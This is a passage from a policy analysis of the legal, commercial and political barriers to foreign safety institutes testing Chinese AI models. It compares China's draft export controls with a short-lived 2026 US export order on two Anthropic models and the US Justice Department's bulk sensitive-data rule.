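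Trade secrets alone do not explain the lack of access. DeepSeek and Tencent have shown that developers will accept outside testing if they can choose the testers. Government institutes are harder to accept because developers cannot control who else in the government sees the results.

A request from a government less hostile to China would help show what is blocking foreign testing. Singapore's AI safety institute could ask a Chinese developer for two weeks of hosted access to a model before its release, and test it with questions that contain no personal information. If the developer agreed, the law would not be the obstacle to early testing. If it declined at once without mentioning the authorities, the reason would most likely be commercial. If it asked Beijing for permission and waited months for an answer, the obstacle would be official discretion.

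On present evidence, distrust and a lack of requests best explain why foreign institutes have not tested unreleased models on Chinese servers. Whether they can get private copies of the weights has depended much more on official discretion since MOFCOM announced its controls in October.

### American barriers

For 18 days in June 2026, the United States controlled two American models more strictly than China's draft would control Chinese ones. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were under export control with immediate effect. The order applied everywhere outside the United States and to all foreigners inside it, according to the Shenzhen centre's June digest. Anthropic needed a licence for any export or transfer to a foreign person or organisation, and had to apply separately for each transaction.

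The company cut off all its customers that evening, Americans included, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. It called the order a misunderstanding. Two weeks later the US government allowed some "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the order completely. The centre's July digest lists what the company had agreed to do in return:

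- look for security risks in the models and deal with them;
- work closely with the government on standards and release procedures for these and future models;
- report any malicious activity involving the models immediately.

Under the order, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let UK AISI use Mythos 5 in mid-June, unless the US government made an exception. It would also have needed one for a Chinese institute, and would have been much less likely to get it. China's draft does not control this kind of hosted access.

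The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data is a longer-lasting barrier. Since April 2025 it has restricted dealings that give China and several other countries access to large amounts of Americans' data. It covers health or financial data on more than 10,000 people, most biometric data on more than 1,000 people and human genomes from more than 100 people, even if the records are encrypted or stripped of names. American companies may not sell such data to Chinese buyers, and they may share it with a Chinese contractor only if they meet federal security requirements.

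Suppose an American developer hired Concordia AI to study chat logs in which 12,000 Americans discussed their health. The American rule's security requirements aim to prevent the contractor from reading identifiable records, so Concordia AI probably could not do much of the work. A Chinese developer sending logs about 12,000 people's health to London would need a CAC security assessment under China's national rules. But the American rule mainly covers commercial dealings, so it might not apply to a free test by a Chinese government institute.

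### Are China's controls normal and reciprocal?

The Chinese government has a good argument that its controls are ordinary. China's Ministry of Commerce notes that all major economies control exports of sensitive technology, and that most AI technologies would remain free to export under the draft. The draft also gives technical thresholds for many of the technologies and went through public consultation. The June order, by contrast, reached Anthropic as a letter, took effect at once, and covered even foreigners who only wanted to ask a model questions.

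American rules also single out China more openly than Chinese rules single out the United States. The Justice Department's rule names China as a country of concern, whereas the Chinese data laws and the draft catalogue apply the same basic rules to recipients in every country. American officials also use their discretion for political reasons, as Chinese officials do. The Shenzhen centre reports that an interagency committee had approved the listing of the 100 or more Chinese companies a year earlier, and people familiar with the decision attributed the delay to fears of worsening relations with Beijing. If the United States wants to inspect Chinese models, China can fairly ask what it could inspect in return.

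This argument works better as a reply to the charge that China behaves unusually than as a justification for obstructing a safety test. The Justice Department's rule restricts Chinese access but lets a British institute receive most of the same data. The Chinese rules for important data and restricted technology make no general exception for institutes in neutral or friendly countries. The US government also withdrew its order within three weeks, and UK AISI gets early access to American models but, as far as is known, not to Chinese ones.

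Reciprocity could also make the problem worse. If each government refuses access until the other opens its models first, neither learns about dangers that could affect both. The audit agreement, whose terms are formally equal, is a better template, but following it would require American officials to accept Chinese testers. That would be hard to reconcile with Bessent's emphasis on keeping the US lead.

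### The cost of vague rules

Vague rules can prevent a test even if no official would have forbidden it. A developer considering a foreign institute's request has to judge whether its test results are "high-value" research data, whether its weights contain personal information, and whether the government might later object to the recipient. Its lawyers cannot promise that all three answers are no, and the developer earns little or nothing from a free test.

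Suppose a company takes in 200 million yuan a month and values the goodwill from a foreign evaluation at 1 million yuan. Its lawyers see a 1 per cent chance that officials will treat the exchange as an illegal export and suspend the business for a month. The expected loss is:

0.01 × 200 million yuan = 2 million yuan

The company would decline, even though there was a 99 per cent chance that nothing would happen. The refusal would not appear in the CAC's statistics or MOFCOM's licensing records, because nobody would have applied. Officials have similar incentives, since they may be blamed for approving a transfer that later causes a scandal but will rarely face consequences for delaying a safety test.

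In June, Anthropic shut out many people whom the order did not cover because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones. A Chinese developer could be similarly cautious for a different reason, refusing to send any records because it is unsure which ones count as important data.

But Chinese developers published the weights of their best models when many of the same rules were just as vague, which is a serious objection to blaming vagueness alone. They accepted the legal risk because an open release brings users, investors and customers. If the company in the example expected to earn 100 million yuan from an open release, a 1 per cent chance of the same suspension would not stop it. Vague rules therefore most discourage activities that benefit the public more than the company, such as testing by a foreign safety institute.

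Clearer rules would affect a developer's decision about foreign testing only if they covered testing specifically, which MOFCOM's statement on API access does not. A joint statement from MOFCOM and the CAC covering both access and test records could lower the legal risk without a new statute. The developer would still need a reason to agree, such as access to a foreign market or an equal right for Chinese institutes to test American models.
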